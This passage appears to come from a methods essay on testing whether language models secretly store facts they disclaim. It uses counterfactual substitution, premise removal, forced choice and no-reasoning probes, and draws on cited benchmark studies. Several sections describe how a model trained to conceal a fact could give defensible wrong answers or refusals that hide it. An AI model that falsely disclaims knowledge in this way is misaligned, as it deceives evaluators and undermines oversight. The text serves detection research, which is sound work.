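Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied substitution to reasoning tasks on a larger scale. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo program, and attached twelve questions to each, making 1,200 tasks. They made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing its people, places, organisations, numbers and dates with others of the same type.

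Handwritten rules kept the new documents coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if an article reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. An AI model drafted the questions and annotations, and fifteen people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. Each fictitious task has the same structure as a factual one, so a difference in scores can't come from one set of questions being harder, which was a problem in earlier comparisons.

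A quarter of the questions require only finding a statement in the document, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. The substitution changes the correct answer to a third of all questions and leaves it the same for another third. The remaining third are about information that the document omits.

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed. The largest drop on any one question type was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on non-numerical inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions.

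Drops like these are poor evidence that a model had been recalling answers, because accuracy can also fall on questions whose answers the substitution leaves unchanged. A recalled answer to such a question is correct in both versions, so repeating it can't lower the score. Yet OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points on these questions when Tighidet and colleagues replaced only the names, and Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points when they replaced only the numbers and dates. Unfamiliar material can apparently be harder to reason about even when the remembered answer is still correct. Stronger evidence of recall would be the model giving the particular wrong answer that memory would supply.

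The researchers also replaced only some of the entities in each document. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half. For six of the seven models tested this way, it was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were fictitious, and it then recovered slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached its low of 91.9% at 80%. The researchers attribute this pattern to a conflict between memory and text, because a partly altered document attaches false statements to names the model still recognises. This is plausible, but the recoveries were only 0.4 to 0.9 points, too small to establish either the pattern or its cause.

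### What the low rate of recalled answers shows

Tighidet and colleagues then tested directly whether models skip the reasoning and repeat a memorised answer. For the fictitious versions of the reasoning tasks that each model got wrong, they measured how often its answer was the correct one for the factual version. This "shortcut rate" ranged from 1.0% to 3.2%, so in the bridge example, models that failed to answer 65 hardly ever answered 63.

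One possible reason is that the substitution removed the names. A name can act as a *retrieval cue*, wording that prompts a model to recall a stored fact. If the examiner changes the Harrow Bridge to the "Velmar Bridge" and also moves the election, a model that has stored the Harrow Bridge's opening year has no cue to recall it. If 63 does not appear, the examiner cannot tell whether the year is in the weights. For a disclaimed fact, the substitution must keep the cue and change only the premises.

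The researchers checked this explanation by keeping the real names and changing only numbers and dates. The shortcut rate for four models stayed between 1.95% and 3.22%, so missing names can't be the whole explanation. These figures understate the effect because they are averages over all the questions, and a question that a model never got wrong counts as zero. The average must have been higher among questions with at least one failure.

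A more important reason is that the prompt told the models to use only the document. A model that obeys will work from the altered dates however well it remembers the real ones. The documents covered famous topics, so the models had probably stored many of the original facts, but their answers seldom showed it. The low shortcut rate is therefore good evidence that these models did not bypass the reasoning when told to rely on a document, but it is not evidence that they lacked the facts.

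### Why following the premises does not show ignorance

In the bridge test, an answer of 63 goes against the prompt, so the year must have come from some other source. An answer of 65 is less informative, because a model following the premises could give it whether or not it had stored the bridge's actual year.

Let *p* be the probability that a model with the year stored follows the premises anyway, and let *g* be the probability that a model without it answers 63 through a guess or a slip. If every answer is either 63 or 65, then

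P(63 | stored) / P(63 | not stored) = (1 − p) / g

P(65 | stored) / P(65 | not stored) = p / (1 − g)

Suppose *g* is 1%. If a knowing model defers half the time, an answer of 63 multiplies the odds that the year is stored by 50, and an answer of 65 roughly halves them. If it defers 98% of the time, an answer of 65 lowers the odds by only about 1%, and an answer of 63 only doubles them, because a knowing model would rarely give it either. An answer of 63 becomes strong evidence again if the examiner can show that *g* is smaller. For example, it multiplies the odds by 20 if *g* is 0.1%.

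Deference rates near 98% are realistic. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. In one condition, the prompt restated the model's earlier answer, asserted a different one and repeated the question. Even on questions it had answered correctly without help, each model usually adopted the false answer: GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 93%, DeepSeek V3 78% and Llama 4 Maverick 57%.

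How often a model follows the false statement depends heavily on how the conflict arises. The figures below give the share of well-known facts on which each model did so.

| Model | False statement alone | After the model's own answer in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
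| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

For the last column, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. Across all kinds of facts, the models followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, compared with essentially every time when told to rely only on it. This change in instructions had the largest effect of any in the experiment.

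An examiner can use this by setting the altered bridge task with a similar instruction. If the model is trying to comply, it is much more likely to answer 63 if it has stored the year, so an answer of 65 becomes some evidence against recall. But the warning also gives a model that hasn't stored the year a reason to reject the premises and guess, which raises *g*. And a model trained to conceal the year can answer 65 whatever the instruction, because the altered premises make that wrong answer defensible. None of these experiments used a model trained to conceal, so an examiner can't assume that their rates of deference apply to one.

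The middle column also suggests setting the task in a fresh conversation. Several models defended an answer more often when it already appeared in the conversation as their own words. An earlier disclaimer in the same conversation could make a model less likely to answer 63, since that answer would contradict the disclaimer.

Those questions asked for the disputed fact directly, whereas a dependent task requires a further step, which can make a model less ready to accept the premise. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise about cause and effect, then asked a yes-or-no question that required both the premise and something the model already knew. One premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The models scored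 90% or more when the premise agreed with what they knew. When it contradicted what they knew, their accuracy fell close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

The models' answers sometimes followed the stored facts and sometimes the premises, and a yes-or-no score of 50% can't show how many of the errors came from memory. Asking for an age in years makes it much easier to distinguish memory from chance. The bridge task also supplies every number the model needs, as the MemoReason documents do, so it should confuse the model less than a task that mixes the premise with stored knowledge.

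### What makes a model side with memory

When the context contradicts a fact, models tend to keep their own answer more often if the fact is common in their training data. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its own answer before it saw a false one. It switched to the false answer for 95% of the facts about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, but for only 72% of those about the most-viewed. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 85% to 54%. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 models on false statements about capital cities, and 17 of them answered from memory more often for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this pattern, possibly because models trained on so much text store even rare facts firmly.

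MemoReason gives a reason not to rely too much on frequency. For one model, Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a document's names occurred in the training data and how much accuracy fell after those names were replaced.

Frequency still matters for disclaimed facts, because models are more likely to disclaim obscure facts, and those are the ones on which they defer most readily. We can therefore conclude even less from an answer of 65 about a little-known bridge than from the same answer about a famous one.

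Phrasing can have a larger effect than frequency. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that rewording the question alone changed how often a model gave the memorised capital by as much as 95 percentage points. The false statement stayed the same, but the prompt ended either with a question and a space for the answer or with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one small model's use of the false statement from 29% to 93%, though such text often lowered it in other model families. If an examiner rewrites the question while changing the date, a different answer may come from the rewriting rather than from the new date.

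The wording of the false statement also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false statements in 19 ways and tested how often 16 fairly small models accepted them. Commands to remember something, formal language, appeals to authority and sentences beginning with "suppose" were unusually persuasive. The models were less likely to accept hesitant claims, reports of what somebody believes, and counterfactual clauses such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany".

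A model's confidence also predicts whether it follows a document or its own knowledge. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had eight models reason about 200 questions with a contradicting document and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For obscure facts, the average rating was 3.0 when models followed the document, 3.7 when they gave neither answer and 4.4 when they kept their own answer. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.13) with whether a model had known the fact beforehand. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose confidence did not predict its choices across all conditions, partly because it sometimes followed a document with high confidence after being told to rely on its own knowledge.

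A sincere disclaimer expresses low confidence. If these results carry over, a model that only weakly remembers the bridge's year will disclaim it and then follow the premises, so its responses will look the same as those of a model that has never encountered the bridge.

A model's written reasoning can show that it recalled a fact even when its answer doesn't. Jeripity Venkata compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions, and found that the reasoning was almost as similar as in cases where the answers agreed. In one case, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude partly accepted this under one instruction and rejected it under another, but both times it wrote that Seki had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar, neither of which was in the prompt. Similarly, if a model writes that it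 remembers 1937 and then gives the bridge's age as 65, it has shown recall even though its answer followed the premises.

A model's claim to remember the *altered* fact is much weaker evidence. Llama 4 Maverick invented support for some false statements, including a village called The Hague in Nebraska. An examiner should look for the true value or for true details that the prompt did not supply, and should disregard the model's general claims to know the subject.

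### Choosing the substitute

The substituted premise should be about as plausible as the true one. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while showing it a passage. It was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and only 34% when the contradiction was plausible. An implausible premise therefore brings out more recalled answers, but it also makes them harder to distinguish from guesses. If the mayor's election moves to 1731, the bridge is 265 years old, and a solver that knows nothing about the bridge may reject the date and guess a more typical age. Some of those guesses will be 63, the same as the recalled answer. A plausible date such as 1931 produces 63 less often, but each 63 is stronger evidence of recall.

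The altered date also has to fit the rest of the prompt. Suppose the task mentions that a ferry still carried all the traffic in 1933. Moving the election to 1927 would put the opening in 1931, which contradicts the ferry detail. Jeripity Venkata suggests that such inconsistencies explain why the systems of Longpre and colleagues ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, whereas models in a later study accepted fluent false passages about 96% of the time. Nobody has tested that explanation by varying only the consistency of the passages, and the two studies also used different models. Still, checking the whole prompt for contradictions takes little effort.

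Changing the premises should leave the arithmetic equally hard. Replacing 1933 with 1931 still requires one addition and one subtraction, with numbers of the same size. If the new version also required counting months or accounting for a leap year, a model might make more mistakes or answer from memory instead of deriving the answer, and the comparison with the original task would no longer be fair.

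The examiner should state the false date plainly, in the same words as the original task, so that nothing suggests a trick. If the examiner asks the model to suppose that the election was in 1931, the question becomes hypothetical, and 65 is the correct answer even for a model that has memorized the real date. If the examiner attributes the date to a doubtful source, a model that has not memorized the year has a reason to disregard it. Because the plain statement is still a false premise, the examiner should not treat an answer of 65 as a mistake.

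Several substitutes are much better than one. With elections in 1927, 1931 and 1938, the derived ages are 69, 65 and 58. A model that follows the premises will change its answer each time, while one that relies on memory will keep answering 63. Repetition also helps with a model that has the year but usually follows the premises. If it follows them nine times out of ten, it has an 88% chance of answering 63 at least once in 20 varied prompts, provided its answers are independent. A model without the year has an 18% chance if *g* is 1%, and a 2% chance if *g* is 0.1%.

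Treating repeated guesses as independent can overstate the evidence. A solver that merely assigns a high probability to 1937 as the year for a bridge will guess it repeatedly, and twenty such guesses are hardly better evidence than one. The examiner can estimate *g* by giving the same altered prompts to solvers that lack the fact, as in a derivability audit, and counting how often they answer 63.

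Finally, the examiner should decide in advance how to mark each response and, where possible, use answers that need no judgement. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared text that models wrote from true data with text they wrote from false data. The text based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, but the difference was three to four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge. A simple rule can distinguish 63 from 65, which avoids relying on a language model judge whose own memories also conflict with the altered premises.

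## Matched tasks in which the fact cannot be derived

An answer of 65 to the altered bridge task reveals little, because even a model that remembers the fact might follow the false premise instead. An examiner can remove the premise rather than falsify it. A *matched underivable task* is a copy of a dependent task, changed only so that a solver can no longer work out the fact from it.

Suppose the original prompt reads, "The Harrow Bridge opened four years after the mayor's election in 1933. How old was the bridge in 2000?" The copy omits only "in 1933". A model that has stored the opening year, 1937, can still subtract it from 2000 to get 63, but a model that has never encountered the bridge can only guess. If a model solves such copies more often than it would by guessing, it is probably recalling the facts.

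A model that succeeds on the copy can recall 1937, but it may still have solved the original by adding 4 to 1933, since that prompt supplies both numbers. The examiner mainly wants to know whether the model had the year stored when it gave its disclaimer, and producing the year without the premise is good evidence that it did.

### Building the pair

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models to handle incomplete questions, which they made by removing a single premise from complete problems. In their procedure, a language model breaks a problem into its conditions and draws a graph of how the solution depends on them. The procedure then picks a condition that the solution needs, deletes or alters it, and rewrites the problem so that it still looks complete. A filter, also a language model, discards any problem that it judges still answerable. The filter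 agreed with human experts on 93% of 556 problems, but about 6% of the problems it approved were still answerable, so an examiner who relied on such a filter alone would count some derivations as recall.

*AbstentionBench* uses a cruder method for its mathematics and science questions, deleting everything before the final question. This almost always removes the premise, but it can also remove the retrieval cue. In the bridge task, it would leave only "How old was the bridge in 2000?" Even someone who knew the Harrow Bridge well could not answer that.

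A test for recall therefore has to keep the name, along with any description that might prompt the model to recall the bridge. The annotators of MemoReason, the benchmark of paired real and fictitious documents, had the opposite aim and softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which could identify a real person behind a fictitious name, as Tighidet and colleagues describe.

It also matters which premise the examiner removes. If the examiner removes "in 1933", a model that has stored the date of the mayor's election can still add four years and get 1937, even if it never stored the bridge's date. Removing "four years" and keeping 1933 prevents this, but lets a model that is guessing narrow its guess to years after 1933. The safest copy says only that the bridge opened after the mayor's election.

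Making a premise vague changes the task less than deleting it but leaves more information. If the election took place "in the early 1930s", meaning 1930 to 1934, the bridge opened between 1934 and 1938 and its age in 2000 was between 62 and 66. A solver without the fact has a one in five chance of guessing the correct age.

### Reading contamination tests in reverse

The closest experiments come from researchers who want to rule out recall. They test systems that look up documents before answering, and such a test is invalid if the model already remembers the answers. They therefore treat a correct answer given without the documents as contamination, but it is the evidence an examiner is looking for.

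Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured how often GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered questions from three well-known benchmarks without documents. They report a range of 31% to 78% in their summary, although their detailed results reach 82%. They then rebuilt the questions using SeedRG, a method that keeps the structure of the reasoning but replaces the names. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer became one about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony. On the rebuilt questions, accuracy without documents fell to between 1.4% and 17%.

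Part of the fall results from how SeedRG selects questions. It tries each new question on a model three times without documents and rejects the question if any attempt succeeds. The high scores on the original questions are still strong evidence that the models had stored much of the material.

With and without documents, GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Questions | With the supporting documents | Without documents |
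|---|---|---|
| QASC, original | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| QASC, rebuilt | 85.0% | 14.0% |
| HotpotQA, original | 83.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA, rebuilt | 43.2% | 1.4% |

On QASC, a multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-5's scores on the original and rebuilt questions differ by 8 points with the documents and 61 points without them, so its memory mattered much more when it could not read the answer. The results on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, are less clear. GPT-5 did much worse on the rebuilt questions even with the documents, so something besides missing memory may have made them harder. Each HotpotQA figure comes from only 74 questions, and each QASC figure from 100.

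Accuracy without documents varies with the benchmark as well as the model. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the documents from three benchmarks and tested nine models, most of them now old. Exact matches ranged from 26% to 41% on HotpotQA but only from 7% to 27% on MuSiQue. Fang and colleagues suggest that fewer models had trained on MuSiQue because it is newer, and that its questions depend more on their documents. A low score on a set of underivable tasks may therefore reflect how the tasks were written.

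### A two-by-two study

In these experiments one model answers two different sets of questions. A cleaner design gives the same tasks to two models, one that has the facts and a comparison model that lacks them. In an invented study, an examiner writes 200 tasks about 200 bridges, each in a version with the needed premise and a version without it. The share of correct answers is:

| | With the premise | Without the premise |
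|---|---|---|
| Model with the facts | 90% | 55% |
| Comparison model | 85% | 5% |
| Gap | 5 points | 50 points |

Both models can derive most of the answers when the premise is given, so having the facts adds only 5 points. The gap grows to 50 points without the premise, because the comparison model can then only guess. An examiner who used only the derivable versions could easily have concluded that the two models knew the same things.

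For *n* tasks and two success rates *a* and *g*, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *g*(1 − *g*)/*n* ]

With 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 3.3 points for the versions with the premise and 3.8 points for those without it. The 95% interval for the gap with the premise runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, which includes zero, and the interval for the gap without it runs from about 42.5 to 57.5. Distinguishing a gap of 5 points from zero would take roughly 335 tasks with the premise, while 20 tasks without the premise would be more than enough to detect a gap of 50.

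The same calculation as in the derivability audit estimates *r*, the share of tasks on which the first model recalls the fact:

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.05 = 0.55

This gives *r* = 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.60. For the versions with the premise, the same formula gives *r* = 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. Its interval runs from roughly zero to 0.69, because dividing by 0.15 magnifies every error in the scores.

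As in the audit, recall has to produce the right answer whenever it occurs, and the two models have to do equally well without it. They also have to be equally willing to answer, and the altered tasks must not contain a way to reach the answer that only the first model can use. A comparison model made from the same original model is more likely to meet these conditions than one from another company.

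The standard errors also treat the tasks as independent. If the examiner had written five tasks about each of 40 bridges, and a model tended to get all five right or all five wrong, the study would provide little more information than one with 40 tasks. The margin of error on the 50-point gap would grow from 7.5 points to about 17. Tighidet and colleagues dealt with this problem by resampling whole documents rather than single questions when they calculated their intervals.

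The table also helps assess a single disclaimed fact. If a third model behaves like one of these two and the examiner does not know which, a correct answer to a task with the premise multiplies the odds that the model has the fact by 90/85, or about 1.06. A correct answer to a task without the premise multiplies those odds by 55/5, or 11.

### When the model notices that something is missing

A model that detects the missing year may decline to answer even if it can recall the bridge, or it may answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two reasoning models questions that lacked necessary information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the problem in its written reasoning 45.3% of the time but declined to answer only 18.6% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9%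 and 21.1%.

Training for reasoning seems to make models more willing to answer. On *AbstentionBench*, two models with such training declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they came from. They often invented the missing context, and letting them reason longer generally did not help.

In these tests, any definite answer counts as a failure. Most of the problems are self-contained exercises with no real fact behind them, so a model that supplies the missing number must have made it up. In a dependent task about a real bridge, a model that supplies the number may be recalling it. An examiner can use Tong and colleagues' five kinds of response, but has to interpret them differently.

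| Response | Example in the bridge task | Evidence about the stored year |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answer with no comment | "63" | Recall, if a guess is unlikely to give 63 |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "Assuming the election was in 1933, 63" | Recall of the election date or the opening date |
| Refusal | "The prompt does not give enough information" | Weak evidence against recall |
| Formula | "1996 minus the year of the election" | Weak evidence against recall |
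| Question to the user | "When was the election?" | Weak evidence against recall |

If the model answers 58 instead of 63, or assumes that the election took place in 1938, it has probably invented a value. The examiner should therefore record the number as well as the kind of response. Recording the number is unnecessary in missing-premise benchmarks.

Experiments with images suggest that models respond differently when told that information is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images, and they often described the missing images. When the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. The same could happen with missing text. If an examiner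 writes "the date of the election is unknown; give your best guess", a model may answer more cautiously than it would if the prompt left out the date without saying so.

A plausible filler can make the gap less obvious. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared the right image with a blank one and with a genuine but wrong image of the same kind. After training to decline, the models no longer answered as though a blank image were the right one, but they still sometimes did so with the wrong image. In the bridge task, the examiner could replace "in 1933" with "by a wide margin", which completes the sentence without giving a date. Another year would not work, because it would turn the task into a counterfactual substitution.

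### Routes that survive the removal

A model may be able to make a good guess at an answer without a premise that is logically necessary to derive it. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *NeoQA* with news stories about invented people and events, which no model could have stored. Many of their questions require two facts from different articles. One question asks what the author of an investigative piece with the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about a certification programme. One article names the author as Selvia Renek, and another says that Renek questioned whether the programme would be robust enough.

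Without the first article, nothing connects Renek to the investigative piece, but a reader who sees only one critic of the programme will probably assume that critic is the person in question. When Glockner and colleagues removed the connecting fact in this way, between 69.7% and 90.7% of the models' errors were answers given as if nothing were missing. An examiner who assumed that the removal had made the answers impossible to derive would have mistaken them for recall of events that never happened.

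The models could answer "unanswerable", but without written reasoning they did so for only 3% to 45% of the two-fact questions with missing evidence. Most of the models were small, but GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers tested on a sample, chose that option for only 25%. The remedy is to repeat the derivability audit on the altered prompt and then give that prompt to a comparison model. In the invented study, the comparison model's 5% on the altered tasks limits how much such routes could have contributed.

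A rewritten task can also leave the original answer in the text. Fang and colleagues kept the documents but rewrote the questions to contradict the originals. Eight models still gave the original answer to between 13% and 40% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions, even though they could say that they did not know. The researchers interpret this as memorisation. But the original answers were still in the documents, so a model that misread the question could have copied them.

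### Keeping the two versions equally difficult

Removing a premise can make a task harder or easier for reasons unrelated to memory. The original bridge task takes an addition and a subtraction, but a model that recalls 1937 needs only the subtraction. The altered prompt is also shorter and may read oddly.

Rewording alone can also change accuracy, as it can in counterfactual substitution. When Fang and colleagues rephrased questions without changing their meaning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 83% to 50%, while Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80%. The researchers interpret such falls as a sign of memorisation, but memorisation does not explain Phi-4's rise.

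Liu and colleagues tried to hold difficulty constant by checking that each rebuilt question had the same reasoning graph as the original. Accuracy fell when they rearranged the connections between the same names, so the structure of the reasoning does affect accuracy. But GPT-5's low score on the rebuilt HotpotQA questions, even with the right documents, suggests that questions with identical graphs can still differ in difficulty.

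An examiner can add two easy checks. The first is a version of the task that states that the bridge opened in 1937. If a model often fails this version, its failures on the altered task may be mistakes in arithmetic or reading. The second is a version that keeps 1933 but omits an irrelevant phrase of similar length. Any fall in accuracy on this version comes from the editing, since the model can still derive the year.

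### Open answers and forced choice

If the model can write any number, a correct guess is rare, so 63 is strong evidence. But an open question also lets the model refuse. Forced choice prevents refusal but makes a correct guess more likely.

In the invented study, if the first model recalls 53% of the facts and guesses among four equally plausible options on the rest, it scores about 64%. The comparison model scores 25%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 39.

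In practice, the options are seldom equally plausible. Glockner and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo four-option questions about invented events, with no articles to read. It answered 53.6% of the two-fact questions correctly, although the facts existed only in the experiment. With a baseline of 54%, the gap in the invented study would be only about 24 points. The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions they inspected and suspect that text written by a language model is easier for another model to predict. On questions about the number of days between two events, GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.4%, almost exactly the 25% expected by chance, so dates and ages are probably a good choice for dependent tasks.

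A solver trained on similar questions can do better still. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. If the tested model might have seen many tasks in the examiner's style, the comparison model should have seen such tasks too.

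Offering options also changes what the task measures, because the correct answer is now in the prompt and can serve as a retrieval cue. A model may identify an answer that it could not have produced without the options. A correct choice is therefore weaker evidence that the earlier disclaimer was false than a correct answer to an open question. A sensible order is to ask the open question first and then offer the options in a fresh conversation. If a model refuses the open version but chooses correctly well above the measured baseline, it has some stored information about the fact, which its refusal did not reveal.

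### What a refusal is worth

Declining to answer the altered bridge task is reasonable because the prompt does not determine the bridge's age. A model that remembers 1937 can decline whether or not it is hiding the year.

Refusal is also an unreliable sign of ignorance, because refusal rates can change a great deal while a model's knowledge probably stays the same. When Gu and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to check first whether it had the necessary information, its refusal rate on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7%. Training it to judge whether a question was answerable before solving it raised the rate to 88.5%.

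Adding text to the prompt can by itself make a model less likely to decline a question. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of the documents contained the answers, which explains part of the fall, but the researchers suspect that having any context makes models more confident. This is another reason to remove only the premise and keep the surrounding text.

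A refusal is almost no evidence about what a model knows if the prompt told it not to use its memory. In MemoReason's questions about omitted information, for example, the prompt tells the model to use only the document. If models fell back on memory, they should refuse these questions less often when the document describes real people and places than when it describes fictitious ones. Tighidet and colleagues found only a weak and mostly insignificant tendency to do so. For reasoning questions, the effect of replacing real details with fictitious ones ranged from a 5.5-point fall in the share of correct refusals to a 4.2-point rise, depending on the model. But a model that knew the missing information and followed its instructions would have refused in both cases, so a test for recall has to allow the model to use what it remembers.

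The version with the premise helps show whether a model refuses because the fact is missing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench includes both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Similarly, if a model refuses the bridge task even when the prompt includes 1933, the missing date does little to explain its refusal of the altered version.

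Marking refusals takes more judgement than marking ages. The language model that judges refusals for *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues give a correction for such errors, which they use for correct answers but which works equally well for refusals:

*p* = (*q* + *r*₋ − 1) / (*r*₊ + *r*₋ − 1)

Here *q* is the refusal rate the judge reports, *r*₊ is the share of real refusals it labels as refusals, *r*₋ is the share of other responses it labels as non-refusals, and *p* is the corrected rate. If the judge labels 88% of each kind correctly, a reported rate of 27% corresponds to a true rate of about 20%.

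A refusal is still some evidence that a model lacks the fact. In the invented study, the model with the facts failed to give the right answer to 45% of the tasks without the premise, and the comparison model failed on 95%. One failure therefore multiplies the odds that a model has the fact by 45/95, or roughly a half. If the examiner has strong reason to suspect that a model is hiding the fact, halving the odds will not rule that out. Rewording the task and asking again adds less evidence than the first failure did, because a model whose training made it refuse once will probably refuse again for the same reason. A model trained to conceal the fact may also fail close to 95% of the time, in which case even a long series of refusals leaves the odds almost unchanged.

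## Answering without written reasoning

Removing a premise gives the model a good reason to refuse. An examiner can instead leave the prompt complete and tell the model to answer at once, with no chain of thought ("no-CoT"). The model then cannot write down that 1933 plus 4 is 1937, so an answer of 63 seems to be evidence of recall.

The argument assumes that the model can't derive the year silently. *Latent reasoning* is inference that a model does internally without writing it out. If a model can do the bridge arithmetic this way, it can answer 63 immediately without having stored the opening year. Most of the 2024 experiments that suggested silent derivation is rare tested a different situation from the one an examiner faces.

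### Combining two facts from memory

Many of these experiments use questions with two "hops", where the answer to one factual question becomes the subject of the next. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer by recalling that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But it might say "United States" because the country and the actress often appear in the same texts, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries.

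Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions, to exclude these shortcuts. They kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared together in any of the about 4.8 billion documents they searched. They also discarded a model's correct answer if the model gave the same answer when the question left out the starting name. For the remaining questions, they measured how often a model that knew both component facts could combine them without written reasoning.

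Accuracy without written reasoning depended on what linked the two facts. When the link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of someone's country of birth, GPT-4o was right 84.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When the link was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. Across the whole set, GPT-4o scored 7.6% without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. The 7.6% is low mostly because 96% of the questions go through a year. The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because those facts appeared together more often in training.

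Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. With written reasoning, they could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born, but without it they did no better than chance.

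One possible reason is the order in which a model looks up facts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers from bottom to top. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, by the time it has found Hay, it has already passed the layer with the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the lower layers on the marriages and the upper layers on the birthplaces. The models still failed, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

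The failure was also narrower than it first seemed. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts that each led to a real one. For example, they trained it on the claim that a fictitious person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Without written reasoning, the model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in about 30% of the cases where it had both.

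### When the premises are in the prompt

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues put the invented facts in the prompt instead of training the model on them. They listed the facts in random order, along with those of ten other couples, and asked the two-hop question. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the questions correctly without writing anything first. It also answered some correctly when the two facts had appeared in the same training document.

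The researchers suggest that the prompt makes the task easier because the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from its weights. A transformer's attention mechanism can draw on any earlier part of the text, including both facts at once.

This exception applies to in-context rederivation, where a model works out a disclaimed fact from premises in the prompt. The failures with separately learned facts, and the low SOCRATES scores on questions involving years, concern premises that a model has to recall from training, so they don't rule out rederivation when the prompt supplies the premises.

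Those failures are also relevant to another explanation, that the model derives the disclaimed fact from other stored facts. A model that had stored only the report of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary would have to retrieve it and subtract fifty years to get the opening year. If a model seldom combines stored facts without writing out its reasoning, an immediate correct answer is some evidence against this explanation. The control is therefore better at ruling out derivation from memory than derivation from the prompt, at least in older models.

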